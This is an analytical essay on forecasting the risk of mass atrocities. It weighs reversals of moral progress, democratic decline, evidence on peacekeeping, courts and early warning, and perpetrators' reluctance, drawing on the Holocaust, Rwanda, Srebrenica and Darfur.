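Politicians can undo moral progress by persuasion alone. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as a bacillus and as rats that carried plague, which provoked fear and disgust. A teachers' manual in the Third Reich told schools to teach the Golden Rule but apply it only to racial comrades. Eugenicists in several countries warned that people with supposedly bad genes were multiplying so fast that civilisation would collapse, and argued that this emergency justified overriding individual rights.

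The theory explains these cases well, but Buchanan and Powell chose cases that suit it, and they play down the demand that a single observation could refute it. Sweden sterilised people under eugenic laws until the 1970s, through decades of peace and growing wealth. Buchanan and Powell could reply that Swedish officials believed they faced a threat. A forecaster would then have to predict what people will believe, which is much harder than predicting whether they will be rich.

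Sauer (2019) objects that they concede too much to conservatives who think human nature limits moral progress. If concern for outsiders grows only in good conditions, it is unrealistic to expect it in harsh ones, where it matters most. This gives forecasters a reason to vary the discount by scenario. A norm that works well in a rich country at peace may justify only a small discount in a scenario that begins with a war for survival.

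William MacAskill raises a different doubt in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks the abolition of slavery was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone otherwise. Most earlier civilisations had slaves but no comparable movement against slavery. The British campaign grew from a small number of activists, many of them Quakers, and Parliament acted while the plantations were still profitable. Others think that industry or democratic ideas would have ended slavery sooner or later. The number of countries that abolished slavery doesn't easily settle the question, because many did so under British pressure rather than independently. The change was also reversible. By the summer of 1944, Nazi Germany was using more than 7 million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them there by force.

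A norm that arose by luck can still be secure today, since people no longer need the Quakers to persuade them that slavery is wrong. MacAskill's argument matters more for societies that would have to develop a norm from scratch. If abolition needed an unlikely campaign, we shouldn't assume that a similar campaign will arise each time people find a new kind of victim to exploit.

### Whether democratic decline weakens the support

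If a false belief in danger can undo moral progress, a free press and a legal opposition help protect that progress, because they give people a chance to hear that the danger isn't real. V-Dem's figures show these protections weakening, though the size of the decline depends on how one averages across countries. Nord and colleagues score each country from 0 to 1 for liberal democracy, which includes fair elections, civil liberties, and courts and legislatures that can restrain the government.

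| Average | Peak | Fall from peak by 2025 | When the average was last this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Weighted by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Weighted by GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | More than 50 years ago |

The average weighted by population is the most useful for estimating how many people are at risk. The average weighted by GDP may matter more for s-risks if the richest countries are the most likely to develop powerful technologies. Nord and colleagues classify 44 countries as becoming more autocratic and 18 as becoming more democratic.

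Some of the headline numbers depend heavily on a few large countries. Only 7 percent of people now live in liberal democracies, but the figure would be about 11 percent if V-Dem had not moved the United States out of that category in 2025. The world still has 87 democracies, compared with 36 in 1975, although Nord and colleagues say the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Re: Russia reports that Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, thinks the present decline is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent. Most autocratic governments are not committing mass murder. The trend is a reason to make the discount smaller, but not to return to the rates of the 1930s.

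### Wrongs that no norm forbids yet

Even a secure norm protects only the victims whom people think it covers. Medieval Europeans largely stopped enslaving fellow Christians, and their descendants went on to enslave millions of Africans. Williams, whose induction from past societies suggests that ours is also committing some grave wrong without knowing it, has a second argument that doesn't depend on history. There are many ways to be catastrophically wrong, for instance about animals, prisons or the global poor. Suppose there are 15 such issues, and we are 95 percent confident that we are right about each. If the issues are independent, the chance that we are right about all of them is

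$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

which leaves a 54 percent chance of at least one catastrophic mistake.

The result depends on assuming that the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one would be 5 percent if all 15 always occurred together, and 75 percent if no two could. Williams thinks his figure is conservative, because the real list is longer and some mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. But mistakes can also share a cause. A society that wrongly dismisses the suffering of pigs is probably more likely to dismiss the suffering of digital minds. Shared causes make the chance of at least one mistake lower than it would be if the mistakes were independent, and the chance of several at once higher.

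Williams wants societies to make it easy to correct such mistakes. He cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. Making laws easy to change helps when a law is wrong, but it would also let a frightened majority repeal a good law. Williams also suggests that people might accept more austere lives to speed up moral and scientific progress, which could backfire if Buchanan and Powell are right that scarcity makes people less generous to outsiders.

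### Setting the discount

The discount should depend on what sustains the norm and whether that support would survive in the scenario. Today, the supports for the norm against slavery include courts that will free a captive, employers who can hire willing workers, a public that considers slavery evil, and victims who can describe what happened to them. A forecaster can ask which of these would remain. A distant settlement under one ruler might have no independent court. Digital minds might have no legal standing, and their owners might be able to stop them from complaining. For each support that would disappear, the forecaster can look for a past case in which that support was absent. The CIA's prisoners, for example, had no effective access to a court.

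The answer can then go into a simple formula. Let $r$ be the historical rate, $k$ the share of that rate that remains while the norm works, and $q$ the probability that the norm both survives in the scenario and covers the victims. The adjusted rate is

$$r' = r\,[\,qk + (1-q)\,]$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a working norm prevents 90 percent of cases, so $k$ is 0.1.

| Scenario | $q$ | Share of the historical rate that remains | Discount |
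|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions much like today's | 0.95 | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| A long emergency with human victims | 0.6 | 46% | 54% |
| The same emergency with digital victims, whom the surviving norm has a 50% chance of covering | 0.3 | 73% | 27% |

Although the norm is equally effective in every row when it works, the discount falls by more than two-thirds from the first row to the last. In the long emergency with human victims, even a norm that prevented every case while it lasted would raise the discount only from 54 to 60 percent. A forecaster should therefore usually spend more effort estimating $q$ than measuring exactly how much behaviour has improved so far.

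The formula also assumes that when a norm fails, the rate returns to its historical level. That may be too optimistic if the people in power have better means of finding and controlling their victims than any slaveholder or secret policeman had.

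## Crediting institutions for learning from past atrocities

Outsiders may still be able to restrain people when moral norms don't. Since the Second World War, governments have built a prevention regime of laws, courts, warning systems and peacekeeping forces. If it works, a forecaster can lower the risk estimate again, although the earlier discount for changed norms may already include some of the regime's effect.

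### The failure behind each institution

Before 1948 no treaty made genocide a crime, and the judges at Nuremberg dealt only with crimes connected to the war. The Genocide Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted that year, obliges its members to prevent and punish genocide in peacetime too. But it created no court to try the killers, and no international court convicted anyone of genocide until 1998.

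That conviction came from one of two temporary tribunals that the UN Security Council set up, for Yugoslavia in 1993 and for Rwanda in 1994. Together they indicted about 250 people. Because the Council had to create each tribunal after the killing had begun, leaders elsewhere had little reason to expect one. The International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002, is permanent but has no police. It can try crimes committed in a member state or by a member state's citizens, and cases the Security Council refers to it, but only if national courts are unwilling or unable to act.

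Governments had also failed to agree on when outsiders may use force. They did not stop the Rwandan genocide in 1994, and five years later NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval. In 2005 every UN member endorsed the responsibility to protect, which the Peace Operations Training Institute's *Protection of Civilians* describes as a duty of governments to prevent and stop genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The principle gave nobody new powers, since the Council could already authorise force, and the five permanent members kept their vetoes.

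Early-warning systems were a response to the excuse that nobody had known in time. The UN appointed a special adviser on genocide in 2004. The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has every year since 2014 ranked countries by their risk of mass killing.

### Why success is hard to see

Nobody can count the atrocities that an institution prevented. In the 1990s the UN kept about 1,000 soldiers in Macedonia to stop the Yugoslav wars from spreading there, and no massacre followed. People often cite the mission as a success, but there might have been no massacre without it.

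Comparing wars with and without peacekeepers doesn't solve the problem, because the UN tends to send them to the worst wars. Suppose, as an invented example, that peacekeepers always halve the risk of a mass killing, and that the UN sends them to 40 of 50 severe wars but only 10 of 50 mild ones:

| | Severe wars | Mild wars | Risk across all wars in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| With peacekeepers | 40 wars, 20% risk | 10 wars, 2.5% risk | 16.5% |
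| Without peacekeepers | 10 wars, 40% risk | 40 wars, 5% risk | 12% |

Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that peacekeepers make things worse.

Treaties can have the opposite problem. A government that is already becoming less violent may be more willing to join a human rights treaty, and the treaty then gets credit for an improvement it didn't cause.

### Peacekeepers and civilian deaths

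*United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compared monthly numbers of UN personnel and civilians killed in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Fewer civilians were killed when missions had more soldiers and police, and the effect was large once a mission had several thousand soldiers and several hundred police. Having more unarmed observers was associated with more killings, according to the summary in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Do UN Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities?* Observers can't physically protect anyone, which might explain why they don't reduce killings, but not why killings would rise.

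The same researchers later studied combat deaths and described the work for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Civil wars averaged almost 22 combat deaths a month without UN troops and about six with 10,000 troops, a reduction of 73 percent. In her study of what happens after ceasefires, Page Fortna found that peacekeepers since the end of the Cold War had cut the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50 to 80 percent, according to *Pay for Peace* (Craig 2007).

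None of these researchers could assign peacekeepers to wars at random. The UN might send large missions mainly where the fighting is about to die down, which would make the missions look more effective than they are. But Fortna found that peacekeepers tended to go where peace was hardest to keep, so easy cases probably don't explain her estimate. In a later review of the field, *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, Walter, Howard and Fortna (2021) consider the evidence strong enough to stop asking whether peacekeeping works and to ask how, when and why.

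That seems right for civil wars in fairly weak states, which provide nearly all the evidence. PRIO's *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This* goes further, estimating that an ambitious peacekeeping programme could have prevented about 150,000 direct deaths between 2001 and 2013, at about twice the UN's peacekeeping budget at the time. The estimate comes from a simulation, which assumes that governments would have supplied the troops and that larger missions would have worked as well as the existing ones.

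### Courts and treaties

*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons, 2016) is the most optimistic study of the Court. It examines 101 states that had had a civil war since 1945, and counts the civilians whom governments and rebels deliberately killed each year from 1989 to 2011. It estimates that a government that had joined the Court would kill about 53 civilians for every 100 that a non-member government would kill. Domestic laws against the same crimes were also associated with less killing, as were more investigations and arrest warrants from the Court's prosecutor.

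Jo and Simmons think leaders fear social consequences as well as prison. Membership of the International Criminal Court made the most difference in countries that depended on foreign aid or had growing human rights organisations, where a government accused of war crimes had more to lose.

openDemocracy's *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later* calls the methods "shaky" and the true effect far smaller, if there is one at all. One of its complaints is that Jo and Simmons counted the prosecutor's actions worldwide and not country by country. A worldwide count has only one value a year, so a decade of Court activity provides about ten data points, and anything else that changed over the same decade could explain the result.

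Another problem is that the study's death counts come from media reports. If joining the Court leads a government to hide its killings better, the reported number will fall even if the real number stays the same.

The results for rebels are worse. Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction after another researcher found duplicate entries in their data on rebel groups. In the corrected results, rebels in countries that had joined the Court killed about 70 percent more civilians. Taken at face value, this would more than cancel the gain among governments, because the average rebel group in the data killed 83 civilians a year and the average government 34 (excluding Rwanda in 1994). However, some governments probably joined because they wanted the Court to prosecute the brutal rebels they faced. *Conditional Deterrence*, a student thesis at Emory University, also finds more violence against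 civilians in countries that joined, and the same explanation could apply.

Studies of other treaties disagree in a similar way. In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared countries that had ratified treaties on genocide, torture and other abuses with countries that had not, and found that ratifiers often had worse records than expected. Christopher Fariss later found the opposite, using the same disputed adjustment for stricter monitoring that he used in his work on human rights trends.

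The Court probably restrains some governments that care about aid and reputation. But an average of 34 deaths a year is the scale of ordinary repression. Most victims of mass violence die in a few enormous events, so a study of typical years can hardly show whether the Court would deter one of those.

### What early warning can and can't do

The Early Warning Project forecasts new mass killings, in which an armed group deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians in its own country within a year because they belong to a particular group. Its statistical model compares each country today with countries in the year or two before past mass killings began. It uses more than 30 variables, including infant mortality, population size, coup attempts and limits on free discussion. The project's 2025–26 ranking, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, lists Myanmar, Chad, Sudan and India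 as the top four.

About one or two new mass killings start each year, and about two-thirds start in countries that were among the 30 at the top of the list. With one a year, the yearly risk for a listed country is

$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{30} \approx 2.2\%$$

The other 138 countries share the remaining third, so each has a risk of about 0.24 percent. A listed country is therefore about nine times as likely as an unlisted one to have a new mass killing, but it still has a 98 percent chance of avoiding one that year. If two mass killings start each year, the risk for a listed country is 4.4 percent.

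The Early Warning Project's own test, *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model*, supports this. It applies the 2020 version of the model to the years since 1994, as if the project had already existed. The top-30 lists included the countries where 21 of the 33 new mass killings began. Treating every country with a two-year risk of at least 4 percent as high-risk would have caught 71 percent of new mass killings, with about twenty false alarms for each new mass killing. Correct alarms did not outnumber false ones at any threshold.

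Even better models would raise many false alarms, because mass killings are rare. Suppose a model flagged 95 percent of countries where a mass killing was about to start and only 5 percent of the rest. With two mass killings a year among 168 countries, it would still raise more than four false alarms for every correct one. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017), who tested another project's forecasts, also expect many false positives because genocide is rare.

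A warning can be sound even if no mass killing follows. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports a 7.5 percent risk of a new mass killing in India before the end of 2026, so even by this estimate there will most likely be none. Sierra Leone's estimated risk stayed above 10 percent from 1994 to 2003, and no new mass killing began. UN and British troops intervened there during the civil war, so prevention may have worked. But if the risk was 15 percent in each of five two-year periods, there was a 44 percent chance that no mass killing would have begun anyway.

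The model is also better at predicting new mass killings in countries where one is already under way. More than half of the 33 mass killings began in those circumstances. Forecasts of deaths in existing conflicts can be slow to predict extremes. In late 2025, the VIEWS forecasting model (PRIO, 2025) predicted fewer deaths in Sudan for 2026 than the roughly 7,200 already recorded in 2025, even after its forecast had more than doubled within a month.

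Twenty false alarms are acceptable if the response is to have an analyst study each country, but far too many if it is to send 10,000 soldiers. The list is useful for deciding where to look, and governments need much more specific evidence before they will do anything expensive.

### Four cases where prevention failed

In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN force in Rwanda, cabled New York that an informant had orders to register the Tutsi in the capital and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. UN headquarters forbade Dallaire to raid the killers' weapons stores. When the genocide began in April, he had about 2,500 soldiers and a mandate that gave him little authority to use force. The Security Council then voted to cut the force to 270. Luchetti (2019), in *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, blames cautious mandates, weak forces and hesitant governments.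 The hesitation probably caused the other two, because the same governments wrote the mandate and supplied the troops.

At Srebrenica in July 1995, the UN troops had more authority. The town was a UN "safe area", and a Security Council resolution allowed them to use force against attacks on it, though only in self-defence. The UN secretary-general had said that protecting all the safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council had approved a plan for 7,600. Serb forces took Dutch peacekeepers hostage and, according to *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*, killed more than 8,000 Bosniaks. The Yugoslavia tribunal, by then two years old, evidently didn't deter them. The attack was no surprise, though few people had predicted the mass executions.

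The warnings about Darfur came early enough that acting on them could have saved many lives. In March 2004 the UN's top official in Sudan publicly compared the violence there to Rwanda, and by September the US government was calling it genocide. The Security Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court in 2005, but it didn't authorise a large UN force until August 2006, after most of the killing. Sudan's government refused to let the force in, and no state was willing to enter by force. In 2007 the Council settled for a joint force with the African Union. The Court issued an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president, in 2009, but has never had him in custody.

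El Fasher, also in Darfur, had the longest warning of the four. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) besieged the city for more than 500 days before capturing it in October 2025, and USCRI's *Situation Update Sudan December 2025* (2025) reports mass killings, summary executions and sexual violence afterwards. The Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) records that the Holocaust Museum warned of genocide in North Darfur in May 2024. The Security Council demanded an end to the siege the following month, and the museum published *Halting Genocide in Sudan* (2025) nine months before the city fell.

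El Fasher had no peacekeepers to enforce that demand, because the UN mission in Darfur had closed at the end of 2020. The Council could still have pressured those who armed the besiegers. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) notes that the Council renewed its Sudan sanctions in September 2025 without adding any names or extending them beyond Darfur. CounterVortex's *Sudan*, relaying a report by The New Humanitarian, says that the United Arab Emirates supports the RSF and that two successive US administrations avoided confronting it in public. The UAE denies arming the group. The Lemkin Institute, a campaign group, accuses the Council of taking no concrete action despite repeated briefings.

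Governments lacked the will to act in all four cases, though warning was mostly available. More accurate forecasts alone would therefore have changed little. But we can't infer from four famous failures how often prevention fails.

### The prevention regime in late 2026

Money for prevention and relief has shrunk. In October 2025 the UN announced that it would cut about a quarter of its peacekeepers because members, mainly the United States, had not paid their dues. The Associated Press's *Sudan tops global humanitarian crisis watchlist for third year* (2025) reports an estimate by the International Rescue Committee, an aid group, that humanitarian funding fell by half that year. If larger missions save more lives, as Hultman and her co-authors found, a forecaster should expect smaller ones to save fewer.

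The International Criminal Court has lost support as well. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of its judges and prosecutors, largely over its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Burundi and the Philippines had already left the Court. Hungary gave formal notice in June 2025, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that September that they would leave. Those last three are among the 17 countries with the highest risk in the 2025–26 ranking, so the Court stands to lose jurisdiction where it is most needed. However, it keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a country was a member. Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the Philippines in 2019, and police arrested him on the Court's warrant in 2025.

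More governments are bringing genocide cases to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019 over the killing of the Rohingya, but hearings on the substance of the case began only in January 2026. South Africa sued Israel in 2023 over Gaza. The judges ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts there, without deciding whether it was committing genocide. In 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide, which Israel denies. Particle News' *Sudan Civilian Deaths Soared in 2025 as Investigators Find Genocide in el-Fasher*, a news digest, says that a UN fact-finding mission also concluded that Sudan's Rapid Support Forces committed genocide in El Fasher.

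The Early Warning Project counted 21 ongoing mass killings at the end of 2023, the most in twenty years. That number doesn't measure how many people are dying, since an episode stays on the list until it has caused fewer than 100 deaths a year for three years in a row. But the count is still hard to reconcile with the idea that institutions are steadily getting better at ending mass killings.

### What perpetrators have learned

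People who plan atrocities also study past cases. Dallaire's informant told him that extremists intended to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would pull its troops out. The United States had withdrawn from Somalia after losing 18 soldiers there in October 1993, so the extremists had reason to expect this to work. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on the first day of the genocide, and Belgium then withdrew its troops.

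Killers have also become more careful about evidence. A few months after the Srebrenica massacre, and after the United States had shown aerial photographs of likely mass graves, Bosnian Serb forces dug up many of the bodies with machinery and reburied them elsewhere. Governments can hide much more by keeping observers out. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) warns that, because of such restrictions, its data may not reflect real conditions in places such as North Korea, Myanmar and Xinjiang. A government that conceals abuse well may get a lower risk score.

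Another method is to kill through proxies. Sudan's government relied on the Janjaweed militias in Darfur from 2003 and later reorganised many of them as the RSF. When the RSF went to war with the army in April 2023, the Early Warning Project began to count its killings as those of a non-state group, although many of the same people were killing the same kinds of victims. Proxies also protect their sponsors in court. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but was not responsible for committing it, because Serbia had not directed the Bosnian Serb forces closely enough for their acts to count as its own.

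Some governments arrange legal protection in advance. Sudan sued the UAE under the Genocide Convention over its alleged support for the RSF. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Sudan Genocide Emergency* mentions that the judges dismissed the case in May 2025. They did not consider whether the accusation was true, because the UAE had joined the Convention on the condition that nobody could sue it under the treaty.

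Learning of this kind doesn't always lead to more deaths. Jo and Simmons report that two Colombian rebel groups wrote internal papers on their risk of prosecution. A commander who reads such a paper might order fewer killings, or might order his men to hide the bodies, so a forecaster can't assume that there will be fewer killings.

### When to carry the credit into a forecast

A forecaster should apply a measured effect only in the share of cases where the institution is likely to act. Suppose outsiders notice a coming atrocity in time in 90 percent of cases, have the authority to intervene in 60 percent of those, and are willing to send enough troops in 30 percent of what remains. If the troops then prevent 70 percent of the deaths, the overall reduction is

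$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \approx 11\%$$

With these illustrative numbers, a 70 percent effect shrinks to 11 percent. Perfect warning would raise the result to about 13 percent, while doubling the willingness to act would raise it to 23 percent. A court can also deter killers without anyone sending troops, so that effect, which is probably small, has to be added separately.

Crediting institutions for learning from past atrocities is most defensible for a civil war in a weak state whose government accepts peacekeepers, because the evidence comes from such wars and the UN has troops and procedures for them.

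Crediting institutions with having learned from past atrocities is much harder to defend for a new kind of victim. The Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. It leaves out political groups, partly because the Soviet Union objected to including them, so most of the Khmer Rouge's victims in Cambodia fell outside its definition. Prosecutors could still charge the surviving leaders with crimes against humanity because the victims were human. No international court could hear a case on behalf of digital minds, and no early-warning model includes them.

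The regime also depends on an outside power stronger than the perpetrator. The permanent members of the Security Council can veto any action against themselves or their allies, and nobody would send peacekeepers into a nuclear power against its will. In a future where one government or company controlled most of the world's military power, the discount for outside intervention should be close to zero.

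Finally, outsiders need time to intervene. In May 1994 the Security Council reversed itself and authorised 5,500 troops for Rwanda, but hardly any had arrived when the genocide ended in July. Time alone is not enough, since no force came to El Fasher even though its defenders held out for more than 500 days. But if an atrocity could be over in days, or if its victims existed only on computers that outsiders could not inspect, even governments that wanted to help would probably be too late.

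## Weighing the reluctance and exhaustion of perpetrators

Even when outsiders arrive too late, an atrocity can fail because the people ordered to carry it out refuse or become exhausted. Mass killing has always needed many gunmen, guards, drivers and clerks. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that most people hesitate to commit violence because of empathy, social norms and an instinctive aversion to harming others. If this reluctance kept past atrocities smaller than their organisers wanted, a future government that used machines instead of people could do far more harm than any in history.

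How much worse the outcome would be depends on how much perpetrators' reluctance and exhaustion limited past atrocities. If organisers nearly always found enough people, replacing those people would change less than the argument implies.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning (1991) reconstructs what happened when about 500 German reserve policemen first received an order to massacre Jews, using the post-war interrogations of 210 of them. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 were mostly dockers, drivers and salesmen from Hamburg. They were 39 years old on average and had grown up before the Nazis took power. On 13 July 1942 they had orders to shoot about 1,500 women, children and old people in the Polish village of Józefów.

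Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes when he told them. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. One man stepped forward and ten or twelve others followed, between 2 and 3 percent of the battalion in all. More dropped out during the day. Some asked a sergeant for another job, several stayed around the trucks looking busy, and others fired past their victims or gave up after a few shots. Browning (2024), in *Ordinary Men*, estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not kill.

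The men who refused to kill suffered little for it. One lieutenant made no secret of his disgust, asked for a transfer home, and later got a promotion. Another man who hadn't joined the shooters got extra guard duty and no promotion. According to Browning, no defendant in 45 years of post-war trials could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

Almost all the men were horrified at first, but 80 to 90 percent killed anyway. Browning attributes much of this to conformity. The battalion had to do the shooting, so a man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and seemed to be reproaching them. Most of those who refused said they were too weak to kill, which avoided criticizing the men who did.

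The men were talking to prosecutors, so they had good reason to exaggerate their horror and hide any hatred. Daniel Goldhagen used the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that most of the killers thought Jews deserved to die. Browning admits that the men's silence about antisemitism leaves its role unresolved. Both accounts give a forecaster little reason to expect reluctance to prevent killing. Goldhagen's implies that the men had little reluctance to overcome, and even the widespread reluctance Browning describes saved hardly anyone. By November 1943 the battalion had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and had forced another 45,000 onto trains to Treblinka.

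### What reluctance cost the organisers

Scattered refusals mostly raise the number of people an organiser has to call on. If a massacre needs $N$ willing people and a share $r$ of those available refuse, the organiser needs

$$\frac{N}{1-r}$$

people to choose from. With 20 percent refusing, that is only 25 percent more than if nobody refused. Even with 80 percent refusing, it is five times as many, which a government with an army and a police force can often find. At Józefów the shooting was going too slowly by mid-morning, so the officers sent another company into the woods.

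Officers also made the work easier. Alcohol was at the shooting site by midday. For later small shootings, officers asked for volunteers or picked men they knew to be willing. In the larger operations, the policemen often surrounded a ghetto while guards recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did the most brutal work of driving people onto the trains. Decades later, the policemen described these deportations with little sense of having taken part. Most of those who had shot all day at Józefów also found it easier to kill the next time, so repetition reduced their reluctance, though one might expect it to exhaust them.

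The best evidence that the perpetrators' distress mattered is the move from shooting to gas. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, watched a mass shooting near Minsk in August 1941 and afterwards asked for a method that would be easier on his men. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, wrote that he was relieved that gas would spare the killers bloodbaths. But gas was also easier to hide and needed few staff, and the Nazis had already used it to murder disabled patients. Browning cites a finding that only 96 of about 400 people in that earlier programme moved to the death camps in Poland. Gas also didn't spare all the perpetrators distress. The men who unloaded the bodies from the first gas vans complained of headaches and distress.

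The Germans could also kill on an enormous scale without gas. In September 1941 they shot 33,771 Jews in two days at Babyn Yar, outside Kyiv. In November 1943, long after the gas chambers had opened, they shot about 42,000 in two days around Lublin. Shootings killed roughly 2 million Jews in all.

The camps probably sped up the murder. Browning estimates that 50 to 60 percent of all Holocaust victims died in the eleven months from mid-March 1942, when much of the killing took place in the death camps in Poland. The killers' reluctance may therefore have slowed the Holocaust at first, and we can't know how many more people would have survived if the Germans had had only guns. But the organisers treated their men's distress as a practical problem and largely solved it.

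### Participation in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide involved far more civilians and hardly any industrial technology. In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, Straus (2004) estimates that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part. He interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed and been sentenced, asked how large their attack groups had been, and scaled up from their answers using the number of the country's smallest administrative units. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* gives a slightly higher figure for people found guilty of violent offences, about 229,000 to 234,000.

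*Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide* (2007) reports that 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men took part, so the organisers needed only about one man in six or seven to murder at least 500,000 people in a hundred days. That averages two or three victims per participant, but the number varied enormously. Human Rights Watch notes that some soldiers with machine guns or grenade launchers may each have killed dozens or even hundreds of people, while elsewhere a whole group with clubs killed one person. Many members of the attack groups never killed anyone themselves.

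Most participants in the Rwandan genocide acted more from fear of other Hutu than from hatred of Tutsi. Straus (2017), in *Studying Perpetrators*, recalls that he expected to meet monsters but found men ordinary in age, education and family life. Neighbours and local officials had pressed them face to face to join, in the middle of a war. Straus warns that perpetrators try to present themselves in the best light, and that his sample leaves out many of the worst killers, who had fled, died or never confessed. Reluctance may therefore have been less common than his interviews suggest. Even if most of the men were as frightened and unwilling as they claimed, their reluctance did not stop the killing from spreading through the country within weeks.

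His sample of communes (local districts) included the only one where no genocide took place. The killing stalled there because the Tutsi-led rebel army had reached a neighbouring commune, apparently not because the local Hutu were reluctant to kill.

### When refusal has worked

A list of atrocities leaves out any that refusal prevented, so it makes refusal look less effective than it is. In August 1991, hardliners trying to seize power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

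Two years earlier, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, other officers took over his army, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. One general's refusal was easy to work around, but the Alpha officers refused together, when the plotters had few other units they could trust.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram found a similar difference in his experiments of the early 1960s. He told volunteers to give what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks to a man in another room. In the standard version, two-thirds continued to the highest level. When actors posing as volunteers refused to continue, about 90 percent of the real volunteers stopped too. Private reluctance seems to be a weak limit, but it becomes much stronger when people can see that others share it. Organisers probably know this, which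 would explain why an officer at Józefów shouted at the first man to step forward.

### How strong the aversion to violence is

S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 to 25 percent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle shouldn't be used as evidence in a forecast. Marshall, an American army historian, made the claim in *Men Against Fire* (1947), and writers who think people have a deep resistance to killing often cite it. He said the figure came from interviews with about 400 companies. But the historian Roger Spiller found no such statistics in Marshall's surviving notebooks, and an officer who had attended many of the interviews couldn't remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the war, and found that the officers complained more about men firing too much than about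 men not firing.

The sociologist Randall Collins has a better-supported theory, though he relied on Marshall for some of his evidence. In *Violence* (2008), he used photographs, videos and eyewitness accounts to argue that people in violent confrontations are usually tense and afraid, and that most of them bluster, miss or back off. Violence succeeds when they find a way around this tension, for instance by attacking someone weak, striking from a distance or having a crowd cheer them on. If Collins is right, the tension protects victims least in atrocities, where they are usually unarmed and outnumbered. At Józefów, for example, the policemen made their victims lie face down and shot them from behind.

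Later research has also complicated Milgram's results. The psychologist Gina Perry and her colleagues analysed his unpublished records and found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they identified with the scientist and thought the research was worthwhile. They point out that the prompt that sounded most like an order ("you have no other choice") was the least effective. Still, in a partial replication published in 2009, 70 percent of volunteers were ready to go on after the victim first demanded to be let out.

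On these readings, people don't obey just anyone, and an organiser has to persuade them that the cause is good. *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide* (Caspar, 2024) reports that many former perpetrators in Rwanda and Cambodia said they had simply followed orders. But Milgram himself observed that people prefer to blame orders rather than conformity, because conformity doesn't excuse them. Browning also compares the battalion to the guards in Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment, about a third of whom became cruel. That comparison is weak, because Thibault Le Texier has since shown from the archives that the experimenters coached the guards.

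People who are horrified by their own violence may still continue it. In *Perpetrator Disgust*, the philosopher Ditte Munch-Jurisic argues that disgust at one's own violence is a bodily reaction that people can interpret in different ways. A killer who feels sick may decide that the killing is wrong, that he needs to toughen up, or that the victims are to blame for how he feels. One of the battalion's captains had stomach cramps that Browning attributes at least partly to the killings. He hid them from his superiors to keep his command. Another officer, Lieutenant Gnade, once hurried his men home from Minsk to avoid a massacre, but later learned to enjoy killing. Forecasters should count vomiting, nightmares and heavy drinking as restraint only if fewer people died as a result.

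### What machines would change

If reluctance did little to limit massacres, removing it would matter less for the killing itself than for gathering and holding the victims. The death camps needed few staff. According to Browning, it was harder to find men to clear the ghettos, and the local SS had to improvise with prisoners of war and reserve policemen. Machines that could find, move and guard people would remove that problem.

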